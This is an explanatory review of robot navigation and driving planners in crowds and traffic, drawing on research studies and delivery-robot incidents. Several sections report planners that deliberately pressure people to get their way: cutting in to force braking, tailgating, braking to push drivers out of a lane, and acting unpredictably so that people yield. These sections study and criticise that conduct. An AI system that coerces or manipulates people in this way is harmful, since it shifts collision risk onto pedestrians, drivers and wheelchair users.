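The main comparison was between three planners. The non-cooperative planner predicted each person's movement separately, accounting for the food stations they might be heading for. The basic cooperative planner used interacting Gaussian processes without this destination information, and the multi-goal version of the cooperative planner added it.

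| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic cooperative | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Multi-goal cooperative | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The planners did not face equally dense crowds, as 46% of the non-cooperative planner's runs fell in the four densest bands that Trautman used, against 19% of the multi-goal planner's. The adjusted figures in the last column therefore apply each planner's failure rate in each band to the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowds. On this basis, the multi-goal planner was about twice as safe as the non-cooperative one, compared with three times as safe in the raw figures. The adjustment is rough because some bands contain only a few runs.

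The basic cooperative planner made poorer forecasts of individuals than the non-cooperative planner but was still unsafe less often. This supports Trautman's argument that the main fault is ignoring cooperation, not imprecise forecasts. Excessive caution made the non-cooperative robot more dangerous, because it often crept along the edge of the room to keep out of people's way and could not steer precisely enough to avoid the walls.

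A simpler planner moved in a straight line, looked half a second ahead and chose the highest speed that seemed safe. When there were more than 0.55 people per square metre, it froze, hardly moving until the crowd thinned.

In the densest crowds, above about 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative multi-goal planner was still unsafe in all five of its runs, and the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 15 of 16. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), describes the multi-goal planner as comparable to human operators at densities nearing 0.8, but that comparison concerns travel time. By the study's definition, the six people who steered the robot by remote control never needed an emergency stop, so their safety record is of little use for comparing them with the planner.

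### What newer studies have found

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce freezing by having the robot find a group of pedestrians going its way and follow them. The robot needs less cooperation this way than if the crowd had to part for it, because the people ahead have already made a gap. In tests with recorded pedestrians and with simulated ones who reacted to the robot, it froze less and was safer and more efficient than the other planners tested.

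More caution can also add little delay when there is plenty of room. In *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) had a robot widen its safety margins based on the errors in its recent forecasts. In 300 paired simulations with a moving obstacle, the share of runs with physical contact fell from 10.0% to 1.33%, and the average journey took 0.68 seconds longer. In a packed cafeteria, the same margins could leave the robot no room to get through.

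Simulated crowds can make a planner look safer than it is. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) tested a version of interacting Gaussian processes that had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs against recorded pedestrians. They attributed the difference to simulated people giving way too easily. Tests against recordings have the opposite problem, because the recorded people cannot react to the robot at all.

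Experiments with real people avoid both problems, and a recent one gives a less favourable picture of cooperation. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance in Constrained Spaces*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people build block towers in a 3.5-metre square while a robot moved between the workstations. They analysed data from 80 participants, half in Michigan with a 24.5-kilogram robot and half in Toulouse with a 227-kilogram one. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they forecast human movement. One ignored people entirely, two used simple forecasts, and two used models that allowed for cooperation between people and the robot.

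More accurate forecasts did not make the teams more productive. Teams completed more work with the robot that ignored people than with either cooperative version. That robot was efficient because people worked around it, and its top speed was only 0.3 metres a second, so the result does not support using faster robots that ignore people. Participants also reported more discomfort with it than with one of the cooperative versions.

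Stratton and colleagues then measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid collisions. The score is positive when a person or robot moves to avoid a future collision and negative when they move towards a more direct one. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.032 and the people −0.041. The researchers suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, though the sites also differed in other ways. The Michigan participants often reached around the robot to place their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck near a workstation and blocked someone's way.

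### Who carries the risk?

These scores strengthen an objection to cooperative planning. A robot that passes its risk test by expecting people to make way leaves them some of the work of avoiding a collision, and puts them in danger if the expectation is wrong. In the example with ten pedestrians, suppose the planner assumes that each makes way with a probability of 0.995, but the true probability is 0.97. The chance that all ten make way is then 74%, not 95%, yet the planner still considers the path safe.

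Trautman anticipated part of this objection and rejected a model in which the robot picks its path and everyone else adapts, because such a robot would be "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. Interacting Gaussian processes treat the robot as one agent among several and start by assuming that people will cooperate. As the robot approaches someone who is not yielding, the evidence from that person's movements outweighs this assumption, and the robot goes around them. Trautman reported seeing this in the cafeteria.

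This reply works if the robot recognises that a person won't give way while it still has time and room to respond. The cafeteria robot could stop from full speed in about half a second, within about 15 centimetres. A faster robot would need to recognise this from further away. But expecting no cooperation did not protect the diners, since the robot that did so had to be stopped most often.

The objection is harder to answer for people who cannot easily make way. In *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* (Martines, 2019), Heather Tomko, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, said that if a robot blocked the pavement she would have to turn round and find another place to cross. Averaging the probability of making way over all pedestrians hides this difference. Serve Robotics, which runs pavement delivery robots, promises that its machines will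 recognise mobility aids and yield or leave the pavement "rather than requiring anyone to move".

### When stopping is unsafe

Designers often use a full stop as the last resort because a stopped robot cannot run into anyone, but it may stop in a space that people need.

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh while a Starship Technologies delivery robot stood on the kerb ramp at the far side. Ackerman wrote in a CityLab essay (2019) that the robot did not move as the walk signal was ending, and that she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She got onto the pavement by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up.

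The university paused testing within two hours of her posts about it, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship apologised and explained that its robots were meant to wait behind the ramp but that its map of the crossing contained an error. Later that day, it issued a new statement without an apology, Moss reported in *Food robot testing has resumed*. The company had reviewed the robot's video and said that Ackerman had travelled "past the robot without stopping". Even if so, that does not show that the ramp was clear, and she had described climbing the kerb to get past. Starship changed the map to leave more room, and testing resumed that Friday under human supervision. Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, told Martines that a Starship robot idling on a ramp had once held her up for three cycles of the traffic lights.

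The Pittsburgh robot was waiting to cross and had not run out of safe paths, so this was not the freezing robot problem. But a planner that counts only the robot's own collisions would miss the danger here, because it gives no penalty for standing on the ramp, and the danger to Ackerman came from the cars behind her.

Stopping suddenly can also cause a collision. On 12 September 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. When he accelerated to get round the robot, it stopped and he hit it. In a statement quoted in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve said that a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead got in his way. The company described the full stop as the robot's "fail-safe state". Chaney could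 not tell which way the robot would go, and he was relying on it to keep moving so that he could get past.

At other times, a person and a robot each wait for the other to move. The deafblind lawyer Haben Girma was walking with a guide dog when a delivery robot stopped in front of them. Girma (2020) hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was. This is the same standoff as in the merge, and it is harder to resolve when the robot is motionless because people cannot tell whether it is waiting for them or switched off. When its way was blocked, Trautman's cooperative robot kept turning on the spot to look for a new path, which also showed people that it was still trying to move.

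Whether stopping is safe depends on the place, on who is nearby and on the machine itself, since a robot that balances on two legs may fall if its motors stop. This affects the rule that every plan must end in a state where the robot can stay safe, and the worst-case safe sets built on that rule. A planner could apply the rule by keeping the robot off a kerb ramp unless it can also get off again, much as drivers keep a junction clear when the road beyond is full. The planner would also need to account for other robots, which can block the way out. In September 2026, a routing error sent several delivery robots onto one Chicago pavement at once, and ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) showed them blocking it.

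## What happens when a robot plans through its influence on people?

Unlike Trautman's cafeteria robot, which only expected people to make way for it, the car in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) chooses its movements in order to change how people move. For every plan the car might follow, the planner predicts how a nearby driver would respond, then picks the plan that is best for the car given that response.

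### A prediction inside a plan

The method treats driving as a Stackelberg game with the car as leader. Let u_R be the car's plan for the next few moments, u_H the driver's actions over the same period and x the current state. R_R and R_H are the total rewards of the car and the driver, where a reward is a cost with its sign reversed. The driver's predicted response is

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

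and the car's plan is

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The driver in this model takes the car's plan as fixed and does not try to influence it, so the car does not have to search for an equilibrium.

The car also has to know what the driver wants. R_H was assumed to be a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and closeness to other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning was then used to look for the weights that made recorded driving most probable. The recordings were of one person driving in a simulator among cars on preset routes. The method relies here on a noisily rational model, in which a person is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(R_H), so an action worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely.

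At the start of a planning cycle, the car measures everyone's position and speed. It takes a trial plan, computes the driver's best response and works out how a small change to the plan would affect its own reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The term ∂R_R/∂u_R is the direct effect of the car's actions on its reward, with the driver's actions held fixed. The product after it is the indirect effect through the driver's response, an effect that a predict-then-plan car leaves out. The car adjusts its plan to raise its reward, recomputes the driver's response and repeats this until small changes no longer help. Then it carries out the first action and plans again.

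In an invented example, a car merging ahead of a driver can cut r metres off the normal gap, and the driver can restore h metres by dropping back. The car's reward is 2r − (r − h)², because it gains by merging early but loses if the final gap is tight. The driver's reward is −h² − (r − h)², because the driver dislikes both dropping back and a tight gap. The driver's best response is h = r/2. A car that assumes the driver won't react sets h to 0 and chooses r = 1. A car that plans through its influence on the driver sets h to r/2, so its reward becomes 2r − r²/4 and it chooses r = 4.

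### What the cars did

The car influenced people through manoeuvres that the researchers had not programmed. When rewarded for slowing a human driver, it merged in front of the driver, who then had to brake. When rewarded for moving the driver sideways, it blocked two lanes so that the driver would take the third. At a junction, when rewarded for the person crossing first, it backed up slightly, which made it safer for the person to go.

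Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then met the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In each situation, the researchers compared a car that had the extra reward with one rewarded only for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. The extra rewards had all the intended effects, making people drive more slowly, move left or right, and cross the junction first more often. If the extra rewards had made no difference, effects this large would have appeared by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The drivers' behaviour changed in the direction the model predicted but did not match its predictions exactly.

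The study shows that a car can influence people's behaviour using a model learned from one driver. The tests don't establish that this is safe, because they took place in a simulator, where nobody could be hurt, and each involved only one human driver.

### Why a leader drives aggressively

In the merge where a crash has a payoff of −100 for each side, a car that plans as leader always goes, because the driver's best response is then to yield. Fisac and colleagues object to two assumptions behind such plans. One is that the driver knows the car's plan in advance, although a real driver sees only what the car has done so far. The other is that the driver fully accommodates the plan, although a driver with right of way may hold their speed to make the car yield. The car may also depart from its plan, since it replans moments later and is not bound by what it planned before.

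The gap example shows how much these assumptions matter. The table adds a third car, which plays the Nash equilibrium (r = 2 and h = 1).

| How the car plans | Metres cut from the gap | Car's reward if the driver responds | Car's reward if the driver does not | Driver's cost when responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts no reaction | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
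| Leads, expecting a best response | 4 | 4 | −8 | 8 |

The leading car does best if the driver responds, but far worse than the others if the driver does not. With these numbers, leading is better than forecasting no reaction only if the driver is more than 80% likely to respond. A planner that treats the response as certain does not check whether it is that likely.

### A long, coarse game that guides a short plan

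Fisac and colleagues' alternative has two levels. The upper level is a feedback game that covers five seconds in half-second steps. At each step the car moves, and the driver, modeled as noisily rational, responds to that move alone. Both account for how the rest of the game is likely to go. The car's plan therefore can't rely on the driver yielding now to a move the car will make three seconds later.

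The planner solves this game backwards from the end, as in ordinary dynamic programming. Using all eight variables that describe the two cars would be far too slow, so the upper level keeps only three or four, such as the distance between the cars, their relative speed and their positions across the road. This leaves a grid of about 74,000 or 227,000 states. The researchers solved the game in advance and stored the value V of each state in a table.

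The lower level plans only the next half-second, with a realistic model of how the car moves. It adds the reward collected during the plan to V for the state where the plan ends. The short plan can then lead towards a position that brings more reward seconds later, such as one from which the car can overtake.

The researchers compared this planner with the lower level alone in three manoeuvres on a simulated two-lane highway:

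- When the car started ahead of the human driver, both planners merged, but the two-level one did so sooner.
- When it started behind in the next lane, the short planner overtook but never merged. The two-level planner did both.
- When it started behind in the same lane, the short planner sped up, then braked and stayed behind. The two-level planner overtook, reaching 39.94 metres a second, almost 5 above its target speed.

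In the last case, a version that accounted for the human possibly changing lanes first drove up close behind to press them to move over, which the researchers call tailgating. If the human moved over, the car overtook in the lane they had left. Otherwise, it changed lanes to overtake.

A longer horizon did not explain the improvement. The researchers extended the short planner's horizon to two seconds and started it from several initial guesses, but it still failed to overtake. With a driver who kept a constant speed of 24 metres a second, the planner repeatedly predicted that the driver would speed up out of its way, and the car had to brake abruptly. When the researchers added Sadigh and colleagues' influence term to the lower level of the two-level planner, the car tried to merge before it had passed the human, and the two collided. They left the term out, so the car and the predicted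 driver respond to each other in turn, as in the middle row of the table.

Whether the car overtook also depended on its confidence in its model of the driver. It overtook at the normal confidence setting, but below 30% of that setting it stayed behind because the driver might do something unexpected.

These are a few case studies with a simulated driver, in which success meant getting in front. They support the argument about what drivers can know in advance, but they cannot show how often such a car would crash.

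### Planning without a leader

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, gave up the leader altogether. Their method seeks something close to a Nash equilibrium in feedback plans. It exploits the fact that computers can quickly solve games in which the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Real driving does not fit that description, so the method uses a series of approximations:

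1. Guess a strategy for every agent and simulate the motion that results.
2. Near that motion, replace the dynamics with linear ones and the costs with quadratic ones.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly.
4. Move every agent's strategy a small step towards the solution, and simulate again.

The method stops when the motion no longer changes. Doubling the number of agents also doubles the number of variables and multiplies the work in each round by about 64. This growth is steep, but slower than the exponential growth of a grid covering every state.

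On a 2017 laptop, the method solved a junction scenario with two cars and a pedestrian in under a quarter of a second. It also ran on a small wheeled robot that crossed a room with two people in it. The robot replanned every quarter of a second, and each plan took less than 50 milliseconds to compute. When one person turned sharply and unexpectedly, the robot changed course and kept its distance.

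The method is fast, but it is not guaranteed to find an answer. An ordinary optimiser can check that each step lowers the cost, but in a game a step may lower one agent's cost and raise another's. The researchers ran the method from 500 random starting guesses on a game in which three people swap places in a narrow corridor. Six runs did not settle on a solution. Five more settled on odd solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other, although the game penalised anything under a metre. The rest fell into three patterns, depending on the starting guess, so a robot and the people around it could still follow different equilibria.

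Even when the method converges, it finds an equilibrium of the simplified game, which may not be even a local equilibrium of the real game. The robot also assumed that the people wanted to avoid a collision. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that this may make the robot less conservative than a planner that expects no help from them.

More recent work lets the roles change during an encounter. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025), a driver who leads assumes the car will yield, while a driver who follows prepares for the worst the car might do. The car estimates the probability of each role from the driver's movements. It assumes the driver is judging it in the same way and will tend to take the opposite role, so it can persuade the driver to follow by acting like a leader early. The driver may be leading or following now, and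 may later keep that role or switch, so each plan accounts for four possible futures. The plan must also keep the probability of staying at least one and a half car lengths apart above a chosen level.

In a simulated crossroads, the planner produced persuasive trajectories despite uncertainty about the driver. But the persuasion and the safety limit both depend on the same model of the driver, so an error in the model affects both. Each new plan is also based on the assumption that the driver starts with no opinion about whether the car will lead, although a real driver who has just watched the car hesitate is likely to have one.

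### Seeing a car go and making it go

Planners can also use models that learn drivers' reactions from traffic recordings. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the task as answering "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The usual training method gives the model a recording of what one car went on to do and has it predict what the other cars did. The model therefore learns what other drivers tend to do when a car takes action X, which is slightly different from learning how they react to that action.

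Suppose a model is trained on 100 recorded encounters in which a driver wanted to merge. In 50 of them, the other driver was already slowing to make room, and the merging driver merged in 48 of those. In the remaining 50, the other driver was holding their speed, and the merging driver merged in only 2. The model learns that when a car merges, the other driver has made room at least 96% of the time. If a robot using this model merges in all 100 encounters, the 50 drivers who are already slowing make room, and perhaps 30 of the rest brake when they see the robot move over. The other 20 don't yield, although the model predicts at most 4 such cases.

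The recorded drivers went because others had yielded, but the model treats their going as the cause of the yielding. In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates P(yield | go), the probability that the other driver yields given that the car was observed to go. The robot needs P(yield | do(go)), the probability that the other driver yields if the robot goes regardless of what that driver is doing.

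*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrated the error with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres a second and the robot's at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot planned to accelerate hard anyway. In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. In 10,000 runs of the plan, the human did not always yield, and when they did, they began to brake much later than forecast. The forecast in effect assumed that the human knew the plan in advance, which is the same mistake as treating the human as a pure follower.

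They then looked for the error in Trajectron++, a forecasting model trained on real traffic. They divided the robot's next six seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other cars' first two seconds. Nobody can react to what the robot has not yet done, so the two later parts should have contributed nothing, but each contributed about a third as much as the first. When the researchers blocked the input that let the model look ahead, these contributions fell to almost zero.

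Ordinary accuracy tests cannot detect this error, and a model that makes it may even score higher. The recorded cars were reacting to each other, so a model that uses those reactions will predict the recordings better. By one measure, Trajectron++ improved by 13.4% when it received the robot's future path, but by only 4.8% with the faulty input blocked. Tang and colleagues did not measure how many collisions the error would cause on the road.

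*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that a planner did better with conditional forecasts, which take its plan into account, than with forecasts that left its plan out. This is compatible with the finding that conditional forecasts can mislead, because they mislead most when the robot plans something that a human driver in its place would not have done.

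One remedy for the error about timing is to simulate the scene step by step, with each driver reacting only to what has already happened. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) simulates ten seconds this way, using driving policies learned from recordings. In one scene, having the automated car yield to a second car also let a third car set off earlier. Such a simulation can still be wrong about how people react to manoeuvres that are not in the recordings.

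### When influence becomes coercion

A driver who brakes to avoid a crash has little choice about yielding. The car that cuts in makes it dangerous for the driver to carry on at the same speed, whereas the car that backs up at a junction influences the driver by making a good option safer. In the gap example, the leading car gets more than twice the reward of the car that forecasts no reaction, but it raises the driver's cost from 0.5 to 8. The most careful drivers lose the most, because the planner predicts that they will give way furthest.

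*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of the work that began with the 2016 planner, describes the resulting driving as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". Even if that is true, it leaves open who is worse off because of the greater efficiency.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, agreed that game-based cars were starting to cut people off, and argued that their objectives were too selfish. They added a term for the inconvenience that the car causes:

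C = C_self + λ · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self is the car's own cost, C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is what the driver's cost would have been otherwise. The weight λ sets how heavily the car is penalized for raising the driver's cost above C_alt. The car gets no bonus for lowering it. In the gap example, if C_alt is 0, the car cuts 4/(1 + 2λ) metres from the gap. Raising λ from 0 to 1.5 reduces this from 4 metres to 1.

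How the car behaves depends on what "otherwise" means. Sun and colleagues considered a world without the car, one in which the car does everything it can to help the human, and one in which it carries on as before. In one simulation, a human wanted to turn right into the car's path. When the comparison was with the car carrying on, the courteous car went first, because the human would have had to wait anyway. With either of the other comparisons, it slowed down and let the human go. In another simulation, the car reversed to block a third vehicle so that the human could pass undisturbed, which was courteous to the human but not to the third vehicle.

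Sun and colleagues also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They fitted cost functions to 100 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway and used them to predict 53 others. Adding a courtesy term brought the predicted paths much closer to the real ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind. This suggests that human drivers give some weight to the trouble they cause others. It does not settle how courteous a car should be, and the researchers say that λ is hard to choose.

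Courtesy also does not solve the prediction problem. The car still assumes that the driver will respond as a follower, so it can calculate that it is leaving a comfortable gap even when the driver has not noticed the car.

A car can be considerate without losing time. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) had 21 people drive in a simulation where they and an automated car had to merge into each other's lanes. The researchers tested six settings for the car's selfishness, and one that balanced the two sides' interests shortened the merge for both. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) studied how human drivers settle who goes first at ambiguous junctions and built a car that responds in similar ways. In a virtual-reality simulator, drivers had better experiences with this car than with cars that always yielded or never did.

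## What if the robot's model of a person is wrong, or the person adapts?

A car that plans its actions to influence another driver relies on predicting how that driver will respond. The prediction can fail because the model of the driver was wrong from the start, or because the driver has since learned how the car behaves. A robot can often detect a wrong model within seconds by comparing its predictions with what the person does. A person's learning is harder to deal with because the robot's own behaviour causes it.

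### How strongly do people favour the better action?

In its general form, the noisily rational model gives each action u the probability

P(u) = exp(β·Q(u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(u′))

Q(u) is the value to the person of taking action u and then acting as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how strongly the person favours better ones.

Suppose someone crossing a room can walk straight towards the door or veer left, and veering makes the walk one metre longer. If value is measured in metres, walking straight is worth 1 more than veering. At β = 0.05, the model gives walking straight a probability of 51%. At β = 10, the probability is 99.995%, so the model predicts a veer about once in 22,000 steps.

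Suppose the person is veering left at every step, towards a cupboard that the robot does not know about. A robot with β fixed at 10 predicts with 99.995% probability that the next step will be towards the door, and this probability is the same after ten wrong predictions as after one. The robot may therefore plan a path through the space that the person is about to enter.

A longer list of goals can still make the robot confident in the wrong one. Suppose the person is walking to the cupboard, but the robot's list contains only the door and a window. Each step towards the cupboard wastes 0.2 metres for someone going to the door and 0.6 metres for someone going to the window. Other things being equal, each step multiplies the odds in favour of the door by exp(10 × 0.4), or about 55. If the two goals start out equally likely, the robot assigns the door a probability of 99.97% after two steps,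 because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, compares only the goals on the list.

### Treating β as unknown

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed that the robot should estimate β as it watches. They treat β as a measure of confidence in the model, not of how rational the person is. Someone who walks round a puddle that the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, but the model predicts their steps badly. The robot starts with several candidate values of β and updates the probability of each one after every step:

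new P(β) ∝ P(observed action | β) × old P(β)

Suppose the robot considers only two confidence values, 0.05 and 10, and gives each a probability of 50%. If the person veers, the probability of the low value jumps to 99.99%. The robot's forecast for the next step is then split almost evenly among the person's possible moves, and its forecast for several steps ahead spreads across the floor. Confidence takes longer to build. Five consecutive steps straight ahead raise the probability of the high value from 50% to about 97%, and a single veer after that cuts it to less than 1%. Fisac and colleagues used about ten candidate values and gradually gave old observations less weight, because a model that fits someone now may not fit them a minute later.

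Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It treats the highest risk at any one moment as the risk of the whole path. If a path had five moments with a 1% risk each, the total risk could be nearly 5%, but the planner would count it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

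Tests of the method used 48 recorded walks by 16 people in three layouts. A simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, flew through the same space while each walk was replayed. One version fixed β at 0.05, another fixed it at 10, and a third estimated it.

When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. Estimating β improved safety only in the spill case. The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people don't react to the robot.

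### When the person is reacting to the robot

The assumption that drivers ignore the car causes trouble at a merge. If a driver brakes to let the car in, the braking doesn't fit the model. The car then lowers its confidence in the model, forecasts a wider range of movements for the driver, and backs away even though the driver is making room for it.

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) had the car estimate β and whether the driver was leading or following. The estimates adjust a safety filter, which overrides the planner when a collision might otherwise become unavoidable. The usual filter guards against everything the driver could physically do, but this one ignores manoeuvres with a probability below 0.001 and guards against the hardest braking, acceleration and steering among the rest. If the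 driver's behaviour fits neither role, the estimate of β falls, all manoeuvres become about equally likely, and the filter goes back to guarding against the worst case.

They compared the two filters in 20 simulated encounters for each type of driver and road. The table shows the override rate, or how often the filter took control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case filter | Roundabout, adaptive filter | Highway, worst-case filter | Highway, adaptive filter |
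|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither filter allowed a collision. The adaptive filter intervened much less often than the worst-case filter with drivers who fitted the model, and almost as often with distracted drivers. When the researchers removed its estimate of β, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of roundabout encounters. When they removed its estimate of the roles instead, it overrode the planner with a cooperative driver about as often as the worst-case filter did.

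Tian and colleagues then replayed 200 encounters between pairs of cars from recordings of real traffic, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive filter classified far fewer encounters as unsafe than the worst-case filter did, but the human drivers still entered situations that the adaptive filter would have forbidden. The replay measured how cautious the filter was, but it could not show whether the filter would have prevented a crash, because the recordings fixed what both cars did.

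The adaptive filter also relies on the driver's past behaviour. If a driver makes room for two seconds and then looks down at a phone, the filter guards against too few manoeuvres until it has new evidence. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres during a half-second delay.

### Nudging to find out

A robot sometimes has to act before it can learn certain facts about a person. For example, a driver stuck behind a car at 20 metres a second cannot show that they would prefer 25. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated this situation with an autonomous car that considered 30 possible values for the driver's preferred speed. The car alternated between watching for five seconds and probing for five seconds. While probing, it chose the actions that it predicted would change its estimates most. After 50 seconds,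 it estimated the preferred speed at 23.56 metres a second, while a car that only watched estimated 19.86, close to its own speed.

In the merge example, the car could edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver drops back. Suppose the car's model gives a 90% chance that the driver will yield. With the earlier payoffs, going is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2 on average, and yielding is worth −0.9. If edging over reveals what the driver will do, the car can go when the driver yields and yield when the driver goes, which is worth 1.8 on average. The information is worth the difference between this and yielding, the better choice without it, which is 1.8 − (−0.9) = 2.7.

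However, the nudge could cause a crash if the driver swerves or has not seen the car. With these payoffs, the car should nudge as long as the chance of a crash is below about 2.7%, which is far too high for a real road. Changing the crash payoff from −100 to −1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.27%. A planner that seeks information therefore needs a realistic penalty for a crash or a separate limit on risk.

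For some robots that act alone, engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. If the motion is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, the best controller treats the best estimate as if it were certain, and no action would make later estimates more precise. Around people, the robot's actions affect what it can learn. A self-driving car whose planner ignores this won't nudge another driver just to see how they respond. The driver also learns about the car from a nudge, which can change how they behave. If they realise the car is testing them, they may hold their speed to deter it.

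Acting on the estimate can also be risky. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, once the car inferred that the driver behind it wanted to go faster, it braked to make them change lanes. The simulated driver followed a fixed formula and moved over, but a real driver might take the braking as aggression or fail to brake in time.

A robot can probe more gently by choosing which tasks to leave to the person. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps someone cook and has to notice if they switch recipes. It does jobs that many of the possible recipes share and leaves the distinctive steps to the person, whose next action then reveals more about what they are making. In simulations covering all 870 possible switches between 30 recipes, it identified the new recipe sooner than a method that only watched. In a demonstration with one of the researchers,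 it detected a switch from a smoothie to a parfait when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. But the robot needs a complete list of recipes, so a cook who makes something not on the list creates the same problem as the person heading for the cupboard.

### People learn what the robot will do

All these methods estimate something about the person, such as a goal or a preferred speed. Someone who meets the same robot repeatedly also learns about the robot.

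Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how long a robot car's influence on people lasts. Their simulated car planned as a Stackelberg leader, and its reward was higher the more it slowed the person down. Each participant met it 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose what to do from a menu. Another 10 people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so any later changes in their behaviour were less likely to be due only to better driving skills.

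The car got people to yield at first, but they yielded less and less. By the last encounters, the online participants were passing it significantly more often overall, and those in the simulator were getting significantly further along the road in all three settings. The online roundabout was an exception, because people rarely yielded there even at the start. Participants risked only points in a collision, so drivers on a real road might be slower to stop yielding. Even so, a planner that assumes the same response every time cannot anticipate this kind of change.

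### Should a robot be unpredictable?

As a remedy, Sagheb and colleagues proposed making the robot harder to anticipate. They tried adding random noise to its actions, rewarding it for varying its path, and rewarding it for keeping people unsure whether it was trying to avoid a collision. Keeping people unsure slowed every type of simulated driver more than the original planner or random noise did.

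They then tested this version on a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of people carrying blocks across a room. The original drone always gave way at the same distance, while the unpredictable one sometimes gave way earlier and sometimes later. Each of 11 participants met each drone 25 times, and the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away. The original drone backed away more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unpredictability makes people yield than that it stops a robot's influence from fading.

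The obvious objection to this remedy is that it makes people unsure whether the robot will hit them. That uncertainty may be tolerable with a small drone in a laboratory, but a pedestrian who can't tell what a car will do may step the wrong way. Mark Chaney couldn't tell which way the delivery robot would go before he hit it.

Unpredictability can also be bad for the robot. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 24 people drove up to a simulated junction where an automated car stopped for them with a fixed probability p. The car scored 0 if it stopped, 2 if it went and the driver stopped, and −8 if both went and it had to make an emergency stop. The drivers were scored too, and stopping was their better choice whenever p was above 0.5. If they had known p and chosen accordingly, the car would have averaged 0.8 at p = 0.6, 0.5 at p = 0.75 and 0.2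 at p = 0.9.

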